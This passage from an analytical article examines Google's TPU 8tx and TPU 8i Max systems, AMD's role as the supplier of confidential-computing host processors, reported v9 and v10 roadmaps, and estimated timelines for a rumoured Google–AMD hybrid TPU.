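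AMD's agreement to buy Taalas, the start-up that wired a language model into a chip, could matter more for custom chips. AMD expected to complete the purchase by the end of the year. It would gain engineers who have built an AI chip for one specific model, experience that AMD had not shown before. But that experience is closer to what Google reportedly wants for Frozen v2 than to putting CPU cores beside a TPU.

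### TPU 8tx

On 9 November, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced two more systems in Google's eighth TPU generation, making four in one year. TPU 8tx uses the same silicon as TPU 8t, but its host processors are AMD's Turin instead of Axion, and its network is TPU 8i's Boardfly instead of a torus. Google says its latency can be as low as half that of TPU 8t.

TPU 8tx is for confidential computing, which uses hardware to prevent a machine's operator from reading the data being processed on it. Cloud companies routinely encrypt data in storage and on the network, but a processor normally has to decrypt it before working on it, and anyone who controls the machine could in principle read it then. With confidential computing, a bank could train a model on private records in Google's cloud, or an AI company could put its weights on machines that someone else runs.

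AMD's method, Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), encrypts the memory of each virtual machine with a key that stays inside the processor. TechRadar describes how TPU 8tx extends this to the accelerator:

1. The system checks each TPU's identity and security settings.
2. TPUs that pass get direct access to the protected memory.
3. Prompts, weights and intermediate results stay encrypted in the host's memory and on the way to the TPU.
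4. The hardware isolates the data while the TPU works on it.

Google claims that this costs almost no performance, but important security details remain unpublished.

Google has not said why it passed over Axion for this system. Its list of machines for confidential computing includes only those with AMD's SEV or Intel's equivalent, TDX, so no Axion machines are on it. According to AMD, Google's security experts have also reviewed the firmware of AMD's security processor in depth, and several Google Cloud services already rely on SEV. To use Axion, Google would have had to build and test an equivalent system first. This explains the choice of x86 better than the choice of AMD, since an Intel processor with TDX would presumably have worked too.

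TPU 8t has a PCIe 5 interface, so using AMD's newer Venice processor, which supports PCIe 6, instead of Turin would not have given the TPU any more bandwidth. TechRadar, citing ServeTheHome, also links the choice of Turin to Google's schedule for qualifying the system in 2027. AMD's processors sit in their own sockets and connect to the TPUs over PCIe, so AMD did not have to change the TPU's compute dies or package. It had already supplied hosts for Trillium in much the same way.

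AMD presented the deal as a win for its host processors, which it said prepare data, coordinate jobs and manage communication with accelerators (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*). 钛媒体's *AMD：第五代EPYC处理器为谷歌TPU 8tx提供主机基础设施* reports that, according to AMD, more than ten large cloud companies and AI laboratories use EPYC as a host CPU. Supplying the host processor for an accelerator does not mean that AMD helped design the accelerator.

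TPU 8tx makes one part of the August rumour slightly more plausible. Google and AMD have had to make AMD's security hardware work with a TPU, and a confidential hybrid TPU with x86 cores would need the same kind of work. AMD also lists reinforcement learning among the uses of TPU 8tx. But customers will be able to do that training with the CPU and TPU in separate packages, so the system isn't evidence that the two chips need to share a package.

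It also suggests that the rumour could have been an honest mistake. Google and AMD were probably already working on TPU 8tx in August, and someone who heard about "a TPU project" with AMD could have mistaken a host-processor deal for a chip-design deal. The main objection is that SemiAnalysis placed the project in the v10 generation. No direct evidence supports such a mix-up, but it would require someone to pass along only one wrong detail.

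AMD's shares rose 13.26 per cent on the day of the announcement. *AI Stock AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Continues Gains* (Investorideas Newswire, 2026) attributes the rise to an upgrade by the investment bank Oppenheimer. 钛媒体 had reported AMD's news about TPU 8tx more than an hour before the New York market opened, so investors could have been reacting to both, though neither was about v10. The upgrade is more likely to be the cause, because hosts for one specialised TPU system are probably a small order for a company with AMD's sales.

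### TPU 8i Max

The other new system, TPU 8i Max, puts two TPU 8i chips in one package. Google Cloud says it doubles the compute, SRAM and HBM bandwidth of TPU 8i and fits twice as much silicon into the same rack space. Tom's Hardware calculated that the package has about 20.2 petaflops of four-bit compute, 768 megabytes of SRAM and 17.2 terabytes a second of HBM bandwidth.

Because speed and bandwidth both double, the chip still needs about 290 simultaneous rollouts to use its matrix units fully. The benefit is for long contexts. At a quarter of a megabyte per token, the KV cache for a million tokens takes 250 gigabytes, which would leave only 38 gigabytes of a TPU 8i's memory free. Google has not published the memory capacity of TPU 8i Max, but if it doubles to 576 gigabytes, the same cache would leave 326 gigabytes free.

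TPU 8i Max is a better precedent for a hybrid TPU than TPU 8tx is, because Google changed what goes into the package. Google announced TPU 8i Max less than seven months after TPU 8i, and said its modular approach could produce specialised systems in months instead of years. A hybrid that combined a finished TPU with a finished CPU die might benefit from the same approach.

Adding an AMD CPU die would be harder than combining two TPU 8i chips. TPU 8i chips can already exchange data with one another, and Google's software already spreads a model over several of them. An AMD CPU die would need a new interface, a shared way of handling memory, and software for both the CPU and the TPU. Yield is a problem for both designs. If TPU 8i Max contains two full sets of TPU 8i parts, it has 22 parts, and at a 99 per cent success rate for each, the yield is $0.99^{22}$, or about 80 per cent. Google could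 raise the yield by testing each half before joining them.

Google's product page listed all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon" after the November announcement. In April, Tom's Hardware had reported that TPU 8t and 8i would reach cloud customers later in 2026. Broadcom was shipping TPU 8i chips by September, so a chip can start shipping months before it is generally available.

### The reported v9 and v10 schedules

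The most detailed dates for the next TPUs come from an unverified roadmap. EconoTimes' *Google’s TPU v10t Roadmap Points to a 512GB HBM5 Design in 2028*, published on 27 November, puts v10t in the fourth quarter of 2028. The chip would use A14, a future TSMC manufacturing process, with Intel's EMIB-T packaging and 512 gigabytes of HBM5, about 2.4 times the memory of TPU 8t. The roadmap also lists v9t, with TSMC's N2 process, EMIB-T and HBM4E memory, but gives no date.

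EconoTimes describes the roadmap as a planning scenario and does not say whether the fourth quarter of 2028 refers to tape-out, first shipments or public availability. The v10t design would also depend on both a new manufacturing process and a new type of memory, and a delay to either could hold up the chip.

In October, EconoTimes reported that the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, citing institutional investors, put the first tape-out of a v9 chip linked to MediaTek in January 2027 and shipment in the first quarter of 2028. These dates fit Counterpoint Research's earlier expectation that Humufish would enter mass production no earlier than late 2027.

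If v9 ships between January and March 2028 and v10t ships between October and December that year, the two generations would be only seven to 11 months apart. Broadcom was already shipping TPU 8i in September 2026, 16 to 18 months before v9 would ship. The short gap between v9 and v10t is a reason to suspect that the v10t date is optimistic or refers to a step before shipment, although Google could run two generations in parallel with different design partners.

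The packaging part of the roadmap has some support. Google had reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028 (James, 2026, *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*). TSMC's CoWoS lines were sold out through 2027, which gave Google a reason to seek another packaging supplier. If v10t arrives only at the end of 2028, most of the chips Intel packages that year would have to be earlier TPUs.

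EconoTimes's account of the roadmap doesn't mention AMD. It lists Google and MediaTek among the design partners for v10t, but describes MediaTek's role as potential. MediaTek might work on the HBM's base die, the logic layer under each memory stack.

AMD's absence from the account counts against AMD being the main designer of v10t, which Shilov already considered unlikely in August. It is much weaker evidence against a hybrid TPU. The account covers only v10t, not v10i or any special version, and the word "among" allows for other partners. Google also announced TPU 8i Max and TPU 8tx months after the two main chips of their generation, so a roadmap drawn up two years ahead could easily omit a later variant. EMIB-T doesn't exclude AMD either, since Intel could in principle use it to connect a stack of AMD-designed dies.

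### When a hybrid TPU could arrive

No published schedule includes a hybrid TPU. A rough estimate is possible with these assumptions:

- Google and AMD had started design work by August 2026, and were not merely talking.
- A TPU takes two to three years from design to deployment, as Jouppi and colleagues estimated.
- First shipments follow tape-out by 12 to 14 months, about the gap in the reported v9 schedule.
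- Google needs another three months to put the first chips into service. This figure is only illustrative.

The roadmap places the hybrid at the same time as v10t or six months later, which gives a second way to estimate the date. Six months is close to the gap between the April and November announcements of the eighth generation.

| Case | Tape-out | First shipments | In service |
|---|---|---|---|
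| Two years from August 2026 | March–May 2027 | May 2028 | August 2028 |
| Three years from August 2026 | March–May 2028 | May 2029 | August 2029 |
| With v10t, if v10t ships in late 2028 | August–December 2027 | October–December 2028 | January–March 2029 |
| Six months after that | February–June 2028 | April–June 2029 | July–September 2029 |
| With v10t, if v10t only tapes out in late 2028 | October–December 2028 | October 2029–February 2030 | January–May 2030 |

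The two-year case is hard to believe, because a v10 chip would then ship only two to four months after the reported v9 chip. If v10 instead follows v9 by 16 to 18 months, the same gap as between the eighth and ninth generations, it would first ship between May and September 2029. A hybrid would therefore most plausibly tape out in 2028 and enter service in the second half of 2029.

Reusing finished dies could bring this forward by some months. A second tape-out to fix a faulty first version could push service into 2030, and so could a late start. If Google and AMD were still negotiating in August 2026 and began the design in early 2027, the three-year case would move to early 2030 even if nothing went wrong.
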